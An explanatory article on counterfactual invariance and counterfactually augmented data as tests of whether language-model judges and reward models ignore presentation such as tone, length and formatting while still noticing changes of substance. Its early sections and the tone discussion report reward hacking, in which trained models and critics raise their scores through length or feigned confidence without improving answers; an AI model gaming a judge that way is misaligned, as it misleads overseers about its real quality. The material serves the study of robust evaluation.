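# Counterfactual invariance and counterfactually augmented data as tests of judge robustness

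## Judges, presentation and the causal ideas needed

A model is counterfactually invariant to a feature of its input, such as the tone of a text, if changing only that feature never changes the output. Counterfactually augmented data is training data that includes copies of its own examples, each edited just enough to change the correct label. Researchers developed both ideas for text classifiers, such as programs that sort reviews into positive and negative, and now use them to test and train judges. A judge is a model or a person that scores a text or picks between texts, and it is robust if changing only the presentation of a text does not change its verdict.

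### What judges do

The simplest use of a judge is evaluation. Many questions that users ask a chatbot have no answer key, so developers ask people or, more cheaply, another language model to grade the answers or choose the better of two.

A judge can also supply the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a reward model as typically a language model that returns a single score instead of text. Training then adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. In the variant that uses AI feedback, a language model replaces the people who compare answers.

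Debate gives the judge a harder job. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for questions too difficult for a person to judge unaided. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's errors. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and it needs a judge who can recognise a refutation.

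Evidence on that last requirement is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics before and after a debate, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Language model judges gained little in most settings. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

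### When presentation earns the reward

A judge that favours long answers distorts an evaluation by a fixed amount, but in training the distortion grows, because training strengthens whatever raises the score. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this on mathematics problems, where they could check every final answer. When they trained a model against a weaker, fixed judge, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge accurate for much longer. In early runs, though, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues got the method to work by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer.

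Formatting also influences judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. More capable judges are less affected by such biases, but not immune. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of those of the stronger MiniMax models.

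People also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, using extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (the pull of whatever a reader hears first). Half of the rewrites helped the side accusing the real culprit, and half helped the side accusing an innocent suspect. Among 369 participants, who each read one debate, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure probably doesn't represent the effect of an average rewrite, because Liu and colleagues kept only those that had already swayed at least one of six language models. The effect also isn't entirely due to presentation,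 because the longer arguments contained an additional supporting reason.

### One argument in two tones

Suppose a judge reads short arguments on factual questions with known answers, and must accept those whose conclusions are true and reject the others. One question is whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, which it does. A plain argument might run: air pressure falls with height, and water boils when its vapour pressure equals the air pressure, so it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. A confident version gives the same reasons and conclusion but opens with "There is no doubt whatever about this" and puts "certainly" before the conclusion. The target, Y, is whether the conclusion is true. Tone is the presentation attribute, Z, a feature that the analyst has decided should not affect the verdict.

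That decision needs a reason, because tone may carry information. If people who know a subject write about it more confidently, then confidence is a fair clue to truth. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give a medical parallel in which a smoker's yellow fingertips may help to predict gum disease, but cleaning them would not prevent it. Similarly, a model in training can adopt a confident tone without getting anything more right, and its tone then stops being a clue to whether it is right.

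In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this example, using factual questions with an assertive wrong answer ("It is definitively established that...") and a hedged right one. Three language-model judges chose the right answer in 92.4% to 99.0% of 500 pairs. When the wrong answers carried invented citations and scholarly jargon instead, the same judges chose the right answer in only 51.0% to 78.8% of pairs. Assertive phrasing alone seems to fool these models rarely, and fake authority much more often. But the accuracy figures do not show how many of the errors were due to tone. Every wrong answer was also the assertive one, so a judge that did not know the answer could make the same mistake. Separating the two explanations would require testing the judges on the same answer in both tones.

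### The causal vocabulary

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and following the arrows never leads back to the start. For the judge of factual arguments, a simple graph has five nodes:

- expertise → tone → text → verdict
- expertise → truth → text

Here "expertise" is the writer's knowledge of the subject, and "truth" is whether the conclusion is true. The missing arrows are assumptions too. For example, no arrow runs from tone to truth, because writing confidently does not make a conclusion true.

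An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves every other mechanism alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match has set the flame directly. This removes the arrows into the flame in the causal graph, but the meat still cooks depending on the flame's height. In judging, an editor might choose a tone for each argument by coin toss and rewrite the argument in that tone, so that the writer's expertise no longer influences it.

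A counterfactual question is about one particular case, such as whether a judge that accepted a confident argument would have accepted the same argument in a plain tone. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) puts such questions at the top of a hierarchy, above questions about interventions, with questions about associations at the bottom. No amount of data from one level can by itself answer questions from a higher level. In medicine, the difficulty is that a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. A model judge removes part of this difficulty because it can score any number of texts, each from a fresh start. However, we still don't have the argument exactly as it would have been in the other tone, and a rewrite only approximates it.

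Confounding arises when two variables share a cause. In the graph above, expertise makes writers both more confident and more often right, so confident tone and correctness are correlated even though neither causes the other.

A collider is a common effect of two causes. Unrelated causes can become related when an analyst conditions on the collider, which means looking only at cases where it has a certain value. Suppose there are 100 arguments, with 25 in each combination of right or wrong and confident or plain. An audience applauds any argument that is right or confident, so it applauds 75. All 25 of the applauded plain arguments are right, since a plain argument has to be right to win applause, but only 25 of the 50 confident ones are. A plain tone therefore predicts correctness among the applauded arguments, even though tone and correctness are unrelated in the full hundred.

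Selection can build such a link into the data before analysis begins. If a website publishes only the arguments that won applause, plainness and truth will go together in its archive, which will show no trace of the missing 25. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a data set limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre will appear to predict quality. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) gives a real example from early Covid-19 research. Testing at the time reached mainly severely ill people and healthcare workers, so in the test data, working in healthcare appeared to protect against severe disease.

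### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

Suppose an auditor finds that a judge accepted 75 of 100 confident arguments and 45 of 100 plain ones. Two very different judges could have this record, although the judge seems to reward confidence. The invented counts below describe both judges.

| Arguments | Number | Accepted by a judge that tracks only truth | Accepted by a judge that tracks only tone |
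|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, correct | 80 | 72 (90%) | 60 (75%) |
| Confident, wrong | 20 | 3 (15%) | 15 (75%) |
| **All confident** | **100** | **75 (75%)** | **75 (75%)** |
| Plain, correct | 40 | 36 (90%) | 18 (45%) |
| Plain, wrong | 60 | 9 (15%) | 27 (45%) |
| **All plain** | **100** | **45 (45%)** | **45 (45%)** |

The totals agree because 80 of the confident arguments are correct and only 40 of the plain ones are. A judge that ignores tone will accept more of the confident arguments because more of them are correct.

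With the answers known, the auditor can compare like with like. If the five-node graph is right, the probability of acceptance when an editor sets the tone is

P(accept | do(tone)) = Σ P(accept | tone, truth) × P(truth),

where "do" marks an intervention and the sum runs over true and false conclusions. Of the 200 arguments, 60% are correct. For the judge that tracks truth, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60 in either tone, so tone has no effect. For the judge that tracks tone it gives 0.75 for confident arguments and 0.45 for plain ones, an effect of 30 points.

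The calculation depends on the graph being correct. If experts also write more clearly, and the judge rewards clarity, confident arguments will score higher even among the correct ones. The auditor then also has to measure clarity and anything else that tends to accompany confidence. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, raise the same problem for reward models. If the negative texts in a data set contain more typing errors, comparing average scores can show a large effect of sentiment even when the reward model is insensitive to it.

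An association can even run in the opposite direction from the causal effect. Glymour reprints a 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones in which open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure for both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Over all patients, the less invasive procedure succeeded more often (82.6% against 78.0%), because doctors had tended to choose it for the easier cases. The same reversal could occur with a judge that accepts 85% of correct and 10% of wrong arguments when they are confident, and 95% and 20% when they are plain. Confidence lowers this judge's acceptance rate by ten points in both groups, yet given the 200 arguments in the table, it would accept 70 confident ones and only 50 plain ones.

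### Two kinds of edit

The auditor rewrites one argument in the other tone and compares the two verdicts. If the edit changes only tone, the auditor doesn't need to list everything that accompanies tone. Such a presentation edit should not change the verdict.

A substance edit changes what the argument claims. In the boiling-water argument, replacing "falls" with "rises" and "lower" with "higher" keeps the tone but makes the conclusion false, so the judge should switch from accepting the argument to rejecting it. A test needs both substance and presentation edits, because a judge that accepts everything would pass on every presentation edit.

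Whether an edit changes presentation or substance depends on the target, the quality the judge is grading. If the target is truth, adding "certainly" to a true conclusion is a presentation edit, because the conclusion is still true. If the target is how well a writer's certainty matches the evidence, the same word could turn a good argument into an overstatement, so adding it would be a substance edit.

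### Where the methods came from

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced substance edits as training data in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowdworkers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They wanted a classifier that relied on the reviewer's opinion and not on incidental features such as the film's genre.

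In 2021, Veitch and colleagues formally defined the criterion for presentation edits and worked out its consequences. They based it on an informal test in which practitioners changed "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checked whether the predicted sentiment changed.

Both lines of work concerned classifiers, but *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) draws on them to study panels of language-model judges. The members of a panel may agree because they all favour long or well-formatted answers, so the panel may not average out their errors as developers often hope. Shin and Sala analyse a simple model in which every score mixes the quality of an answer with one nuisance feature. They prove that, even with unlimited data, one cannot tell from the scores alone which shared pattern is quality. Changing the nuisance feature while holding quality fixed makes this possible, because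 the pattern that changes is then the nuisance.

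## Stating what the judge must ignore and what it must still notice

### Three strengths of invariance

Let X be a text, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the presentation attribute Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. Veitch and colleagues call a judge f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost surely, for all values z and z′.

In the running example, X(plain) and X(confident) are the same argument in two tones, and f must give both the same score. "Almost surely" permits exceptions only among texts that have zero probability of occurring. "For all values" matters when Z has more than two values. If tone can be hedged, plain or confident, all three versions must get the same score.

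A language-model judge may give the same text different scores on different runs, and *JudgeSense* (2026) warns against mistaking this noise for an effect of wording. For such a judge, f(x) can stand for the average score, or the probability of acceptance, over many runs on x.

Two weaker conditions are easy to confuse with this one. Distributional invariance requires only that the scores as a whole have the same distribution whichever tone an editor sets:

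P(f(X) | do(Z = z)) = P(f(X) | do(Z = z′)).

A zero average effect requires only that the mean score stays the same. The following invented scores meet both of the weaker conditions and fail the strict one completely.

| Argument | Plain | Confident | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| C | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| D | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| **Mean** | **7.5** | **7.5** | **0** |

The judge gives one 6, one 7, one 8 and one 9 in either tone, but each individual score changes by 2 when the tone changes. A developer who compared averages would find no effect of tone. A model in training could still exploit this judge by learning to write A and C confidently and B and D plainly, which would raise its mean score from 7.5 to 8.5 without improving any argument.

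Strict invariance implies equal distributions, and equal distributions imply equal means. But the table shows that distributions can be equal without strict invariance, and means can be equal when distributions differ. Suppose four plain arguments score 7, 7, 8 and 8, and their confident versions score 5, 9, 6 and 10. Both means are 7.5, but with a pass mark of 7, all four plain arguments pass and only two confident ones do.

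*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses two coin tosses to separate the strict and distributional conditions. One coin is Z, the other is hidden, and the output is 1 if they differ. The output is 1 half the time whatever Z is, but turning Z over always changes it. Similarly, a judge might accept 60 of 100 arguments when they are written in a plain tone and 60 when the same arguments are written in a confident one. Its verdict may never depend on tone, or it may change on as many as 80 arguments, if the judge accepts 20 in both tones, 40 only when plain and another 40 only when confident.

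Fawkes and Evans also prove that the two conditions are equivalent if one compares distributions among texts with the same original output. In the table, A is the only argument that scores 6 when plain, and its confident version scores 8, so this comparison reveals the mismatch.

Papers on reward models do not all use the same definition of counterfactual invariance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use the strict definition and note that the statistical condition they enforce in training is necessary for it but not sufficient. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, cite Veitch and colleagues for "causal invariance" but write it as statistical independence between the reward and the irrelevant features. A strictly invariant judge can fail that condition. For example, the truth-tracking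 judge described earlier ignores tone but accepts confident arguments more often than plain ones. The causal graph determines which independence condition an invariant judge must satisfy.

### Which features belong in Z

The definition applies to any Z, even a poorly chosen one, so the analyst has to choose Z with care. They can't do this from the data alone, for instance by listing every word that predicts the label. Eisenstein (2022) shows why in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using sentences such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, although swapping the food would not change what any reviewer thought of the meal.

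A feature can also be essential without predicting the label by itself. Suppose that happy and unhappy reviewers both use negation in exactly half of their sentences, so that "wasn't disappointing" is as common as "was delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses the meaning. A feature's correlation with the label therefore doesn't establish whether the feature matters. Eisenstein concludes that an analyst can identify spurious correlations only by using knowledge of the task.

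Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe how a feature relates to the correct label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would change that text's label to the one in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so even a perfect reader relies on it together with the rest of the text. Joshi and colleagues found that removing features of this kind from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

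A judge of factual arguments should ignore an added "certainly", so that word belongs in Z, but it must notice an added "not". The size of an edit doesn't determine whether the verdict should change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that changing a two-word quantifier can alter what a claim covers, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave the correct verdict unchanged.

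### When one edit does two jobs

Length is harder to classify than the word "certainly". Suppose the target is how useful readers find an argument, and an analyst wants the judge to ignore length. Veitch and colleagues divide a text into three parts by how each relates to Z and Y. The table applies their division to a longer version of the boiling-water argument.

| Part of the text | Example | Can an invariant judge use it? |
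|---|---|---|
| Z does not affect it | The link between air pressure and boiling | Yes |
| Z affects it, but it does not affect Y | "This question deserves careful thought" | No |
| Z affects it, and it affects Y | "At 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90°C" | No |

The sentence about 3,000 metres makes the argument longer and also gives readers a fact to check. Veitch and colleagues' own example is an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer and more detailed review, which other shoppers then find more helpful. Because an invariant judge can depend only on what Z leaves alone, it must discard the detail along with the padding. Veitch and colleagues prove that this holds even where the shared part would improve predictions in every setting, so the invariant judge is not always the best one. (If the target is truth, which shapes the text instead of responding to it, the shared part is whatever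 both truth and Z influence.)

People disagree about where this shared part begins. Chen and colleagues asked three annotators whether edits made a scientific claim go further beyond its evidence. Pairs of annotators agreed at least 97% of the time about changes to formatting, register and word order. They agreed only 69% of the time about padding and 40% about elaboration, so the researchers excluded both kinds.

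Part of the trouble was that the model writing the padding had inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. With a filter for such phrases, the share of edits that a majority of annotators considered a real change fell from 67% to 11%, in batches of 46, but their agreement with one another hardly changed. One annotator still thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the claim, and the other two almost never did. Better editing would not settle this disagreement about the meaning of a claim.

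The same entanglement affects edits to substance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that rewriting an answer to improve one real quality can also inadvertently change how it is presented.

A broad Z can leave the judge with nothing to use. Fawkes and Evans prove that, when all variables are discrete, an invariant function can almost never use a variable that Z affects. If Z affects every variable, the only invariant functions are almost always constants. The exceptions are models with exact coincidences. For example, a score that depends only on whether the word count is odd or even is invariant to an edit that always adds two words. Careful rewriting is also such an exception, because the editor deliberately keeps the meaning fixed while changing the wording. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason to define Z narrowly than as proof that invariant judges are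 impossible. If changing "confidence" may also change the reasons, the caveats and the conclusion, no useful judge can be invariant to it.

The remedy is to define Z as a specific edit, together with a list of what the edit must preserve. "Confidence" is too vague, but it is reasonable to ask a judge to ignore whether an argument contains phrases of certainty when every reason, figure, caveat and conclusion is unchanged. "Length" has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues remark that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into its counterfactual of length 50. Shortening the response means removing content, some of which may matter. An analyst could instead define Z as the number of sentences that make no claim.

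### Whether clarity and confidence are evidence

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) class confidence and verbosity as non-evidential cues, though some would object that a sensible judge should consider tone even when Z is narrow. Their paper, *Faithful or Fabricated?*, requires the judge's ranking and explanation to stay the same when these cues change but the evidence does not. In their experiments, the cues shifted the verdicts of language-model judges even between identical summaries, where neither text could be better.

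But in ordinary writing, tone can be a clue to whether an argument is correct. Among the 200 invented arguments described earlier, 80 confident and 40 plain ones were correct. A judge that understood none of them would be right 60% of the time if it accepted them all, and 70% of the time if it accepted only the confident ones, since it would then also reject 60 wrong arguments. Ignoring tone would make this judge less accurate.

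Ignoring tone loses less accuracy as the judge gets better at checking arguments. The truth-tracking judge was right on 176 of the 200 arguments, or 88%. Of the 25 confident arguments it rejected, 17 were wrong, and of the 45 plain ones it accepted, 36 were correct. If it reversed these verdicts because of tone, it would be less accurate in both groups.

Tone also stops being a clue once every writer sounds confident, as a model in training may learn to do. The judge that follows tone would then accept all 200 arguments, and its accuracy would fall back to 60%. So whether a judge should use tone as evidence depends largely on who controls the tone and what they gain from the verdict. Confidence may be fair evidence when sorting old letters whose writers never expected a judge, but using it in a debate or a reward model encourages writers to fake it.

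Words that express confidence can also be part of the substance. Chen and colleagues' judges, for example, must notice a change from "may improve" to "improves". Tapwal and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which language-model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. A judge that penalises uncertainty would push writers to drop hedges that the evidence requires.

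Clarity raises a different problem, because a reader may take it as a sign that the writer is right. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people judged factual statements printed in black or yellow ink on white. They judged the easily read black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, while the yellow ones stayed at chance level. Ink colour has no bearing on truth, so ease of reading can mislead. The experiment did not test whether clear reasoning tends to be correct.

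Clarity can also help a reader follow and check the reasoning, and strict invariance forbids this benefit too. A judge that accepts a sound argument when it is clear but rejects it when it is muddled violates strict invariance, even though the clear version led it to the right answer. A one-sided rule seems more sensible for clarity. Clearer writing may help the judge accept a true conclusion or reject a false one, but it must never make a false conclusion more acceptable. Testing this rule requires questions with known answers, while testing strict invariance does not.

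### Why invariance is not enough

A constant judge, such as the earlier one that accepts everything, is invariant to every attribute. Training can produce such a judge by accident. When Veitch and colleagues penalised a classifier too strongly for depending on negation words, it gave every input the same label, and its accuracy on the group of examples it handled worst fell to zero.

A judge's verdict must therefore also change when an edit to the substance changes the correct verdict. The two requirements were paired before they were applied to language-model judges. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something causally unrelated to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make roughly the smallest change that should flip the label.

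Chen and colleagues express the two criteria as rates. S is the share of presentation edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and R is the share of substance edits that change it. The constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average one half, so the average cannot distinguish them. Chen and colleagues also prove that any combination of S and R is possible, so even a perfect score on invariance tests gives no information about R.

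They then measured both rates on seven judges, using edits whose effect a majority of annotators had confirmed. Each judge graded how well a claim fitted its evidence, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above. On average S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the real changes. The judges detected 38% of edits that widened what a claim covered, 26% of edits that made it sound stronger, and 21% of edits that removed a hedge. The seven were mostly small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout, and today's strongest models may do better. A coarse grading scale could also hide changes that a judge detected.

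Others had measured this second property in judges before Chen and colleagues, who believed they were the first. *MAWILE* (2026) lists a 2024 benchmark, FBI, that tested whether judges noticed when answers had been damaged in known ways. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues combined tests that reverse the correct verdict with tests of layout, paraphrase and length. They also edited records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of 16 records correctly when the edits made the agent meet the grading criteria, but only 11 of 16 when the edits made it violate them.

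### Contrast sets

R has a weakness of its own, because it counts any change of verdict, including a change from right to wrong. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a measure that avoids this. A contrast set is a group of texts close to one original, each with its own correct label. Experts make the texts by hand, usually with small edits that change the label. A model is contrast-consistent on a set if it labels every text in it correctly:

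ŷ = y′ for every (x′, y′) in the set,

where y′ is the correct label of text x′ and ŷ is the model's answer. In their results Gardner and colleagues also required a correct answer on the original. This matters for the constant judge. On a true argument and its false twin it gets exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten data sets. On film reviews, a classifier labelled 93.8% of the original test reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly, but it labelled both reviews in a pair correctly only 77.8% of the time. Human readers did almost equally well on original and edited reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edits had not simply made the task harder. Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can reveal errors in a model's decision boundary but cannot confirm that the boundary is right everywhere, because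 nobody can label every text near the original.

Their sets mostly contain substance edits. Adding presentation edits lets one test check both that the judge ignores presentation and that it notices changes in substance. The boiling-water argument then has four versions, and the judge should accept both true ones and reject both false ones.

| Judge | True, plain | True, confident | False, plain | False, confident |
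|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Accepts everything | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Follows tone | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Reverses the truth | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Swayed by confidence | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |

Only the judge that tracks truth is correct on all four. The judge that reverses the truth keeps its verdict after every presentation edit and changes it after every substance edit, so it scores S = 1 and R = 1 while being wrong every time. The judge swayed by confidence would pass a substance test in plain tone and a presentation test on the true argument. It errs only when a false argument is confident, the case that matters most in a debate.

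### Judges that score and judges that compare

For a judge that scores one text at a time, the analyst must decide whether invariance applies to the score or only to the verdict. Suppose a judge accepts anything above 7, and a confident tone raises an argument's score from 7.2 to 9. The verdict stays the same, so the change doesn't affect a user who needs only a yes or no. But if the score serves as a reward, training will still favour a confident tone, so a reward model's score must itself be invariant.

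Exact equality is a harsher test on a fine scale. Dev and colleagues found judges fairly robust on two safety benchmarks with mainly yes-or-no verdicts, and more fragile on student essays marked from 1 to 6. On the essays, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected mark to only 40% of paraphrases. That figure rests on ten essays, and it counts a mark that is one point off as a complete failure. A practical version of the criterion allows a tolerance chosen in advance:

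|f(X(z)) − f(X(z′))| ≤ ε.

The substance criterion becomes a matter of direction, so the sound argument must score higher than its spoiled copy, and by more than ε.

A judge that compares two texts needs the conditions in another form. If it is given the same argument in both tones, it should declare a tie. Tapwal and colleagues treat a tie as a separate outcome and measure how often a judge declares one when two texts are effectively equal. They expect the remaining verdicts to split evenly between the two texts. A judge that has to pick a winner can meet only the even-split condition, by choosing each version half the time when the order is random.

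When the judge compares two different arguments, a and b, its verdict should be the same in all four combinations of plain and confident tone. Testing only matched tones could miss a bias toward confidence. Suppose a deserves 7 and b deserves 6.5, but the judge adds one point for a confident tone. Argument a wins when both are plain (7 to 6.5) and when both are confident (8 to 7.5), but loses when only b is confident (7 to 7.5).

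Edits to substance also need care when the judge compares two arguments. Adding an error to argument a should never help it, but if a was already losing, the verdict should stay the same. The cleanest test pairs an argument with a copy that has an added error. The judge must choose the original, even when the copy is worded confidently and the original plainly.

For many reward models the scoring and comparing forms are linked by a formula. The Bradley–Terry model, which Wang and colleagues use, turns two rewards into a probability that people prefer a to b:

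P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

If tone doesn't change r(a) or r(b), it doesn't change this probability either. If a confident tone adds 2 to the reward, the formula gives the confident version of an argument an 88% chance of beating the plain version. An invariant reward model would give it a 50% chance.

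## Choosing a causal graph and finding what can be tested

An ordinary data set contains each argument in only one tone, so an analyst cannot tell from it whether a judge would give the same argument the same score in another tone. Veitch and colleagues instead looked for statistical patterns, called independence signatures, that every invariant judge must show in ordinary data. To check for one, an analyst needs only the judge's scores, the tone of each argument and sometimes the correct answers. There are two possible signatures, which usually conflict, and the right one depends on how the data came about.

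### The two graphs

Both graphs divide a text into the three parts described earlier, here called the core, the surface and the shared part. The core is whatever tone does not affect, such as the reasons. The surface is the part that tone affects but that has no causal link with the target, such as "There is no doubt whatever about this". The shared part has causal links with both tone and the target.

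In the causal direction, the text causes the label:

- core → label
- tone → shared part → label
- tone → surface

Veitch and colleagues give the example of "helpful" votes on a product review, which shoppers cast after reading it.

In the anti-causal direction, the label causes the text:

- label → core
- label → shared part ← tone
- tone → surface

Here the example is the star rating of a film review. The reviewer has an opinion first and writes the text to explain it.

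Each graph also has a dashed line between tone and label. It stands for any association that comes from confounding or selection.

### Fitting the graphs to judging tasks

In a preference data set, people read an argument and then vote on it, so the causal direction runs from the argument to the vote. Wang and colleagues draw their graph for reward models this way. They add a direct arrow from the presentation attribute to the vote because voters may favour some kinds of presentation, such as long answers.

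When a question has a known answer, that answer comes before the arguments about it. For example, water boiled at a lower temperature on mountains before anyone argued about it. In a debate, the organiser decides who gets the true side, and each debater then looks for reasons to support their side. Truth therefore affects the text, as in the anti-causal graph. Applying that graph to debates is an interpretation, since Veitch and colleagues wrote about reviews and sentence pairs, not judges of arguments.

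A task's topic alone does not determine whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Eisenstein notes that many language tasks fit either graph, because the writer may have had the label in mind while writing, or an annotator may have chosen it after reading. If annotators decided which arguments were correct by reading them, the labels record their opinions, as votes do. The causal graph, in which the text causes the label, then applies even if the column is headed "truth". An analyst therefore has to find out who produced the labels and when.

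The anti-causal graph has no arrow from truth to tone, so it does not fit if having the true side changes how a writer sounds. An association between truth and tone would not prove that effect. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. A shared cause, which the graph's dashed line already allows for, could explain the difference, because a model that knows little about a question is more likely both to hedge and to be wrong.

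Random assignment gives stronger evidence of an arrow. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) ran a detective game in which players questioned two copies of GPT-4.1. The program chose one copy at random and permitted it to deceive, while the other had to tell the truth. The deceptive copy hedged in 29.8% of its turns and the truthful one in 16.6%. Since the roles were assigned at random, the role must have caused the difference. However, lying about one's own guilt in a story is a different task from defending a false answer to a factual question.

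In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closer to an ordinary debate by having four models argue both for and against their own prior opinions on 145 subjective questions. GPT-5-chat compared the arguments and rated those that went against a model's opinion as clearer and more aggressive. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't directly show how arguments for true and false answers differ. But a debater who knows the answer and has to defend the wrong one may well change its tone too. This is worth checking before using the anti-causal graph for debates, for instance by counting hedges and attacks on each side.

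### What an invariant judge must show

An invariant judge can depend only on the core of a text. Veitch and colleagues prove that the core is well defined whenever Z is discrete, as it is with two tones. They then use each graph to work out when the core is statistically independent of Z, because a judge that uses only the core must be independent of Z under the same conditions. In their theorem, f is any counterfactually invariant judge and "⊥" means "is independent of".

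| Graph | Conditions | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | None beyond the graph; Y and Z may have a common cause, a selection effect or both | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Causal | No selection on Y and Z; a common cause is allowed | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal | No common cause of Y and Z; selection is allowed; the association is purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

**Known answers.** Truth affects the core and is associated with tone, so the core and tone are associated in the data as a whole. This association disappears when we look only at arguments with true conclusions, or only at those with false ones. An invariant judge must therefore give confident and plain arguments the same distribution of scores within each group. The truth-tracking judge described earlier does so, because it accepts 90% of correct arguments and 15% of wrong ones in either tone.

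The core affects the vote, and tone is connected to the vote through the shared part or a common cause. The vote is therefore a collider, and it creates no link between core and tone unless we condition on it. If the arguments were not selected by vote, an invariant judge must score confident and plain ones alike across the whole set.

**Votes with selection.** Suppose a website's archive keeps arguments according to their votes and their tone. Anyone who uses the archive has then conditioned on a consequence of the vote, which links core and tone. Comparing arguments with the same vote removes this link, but only if tone and vote have no common cause and their association is purely spurious. "Purely spurious" means that once the core and the tone are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the vote:

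Y ⊥ X given core and Z.

If either condition fails, fixing the vote creates a new link between core and tone, as applause linked plainness with truth in the earlier example. When both a common cause and selection affect the votes, the theorem provides no signature.

The purely spurious condition is hard to meet in language. Joshi and colleagues point out that a feature can be associated with a label through both habit and meaning. In their example, crowdworkers asked to write sentences that contradicted a given one tended to add "not". The word therefore predicted contradiction, but it also reverses what a sentence claims. The condition fails for a similar reason when an enthusiastic review wins votes through its extra detail.

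An arrow from truth to tone would not invalidate the signature for known answers, because comparing arguments with the same truth value also blocks that route. A problem arises when something else affects both the tone and the core. For example, a writer with strong evidence may sound confident and also give better reasons. Confident true arguments would then be better argued than plain true ones, and an invariant judge would rightly score them higher. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach. Forcing a judge to satisfy the signature on such data makes it discard information it could legitimately use.

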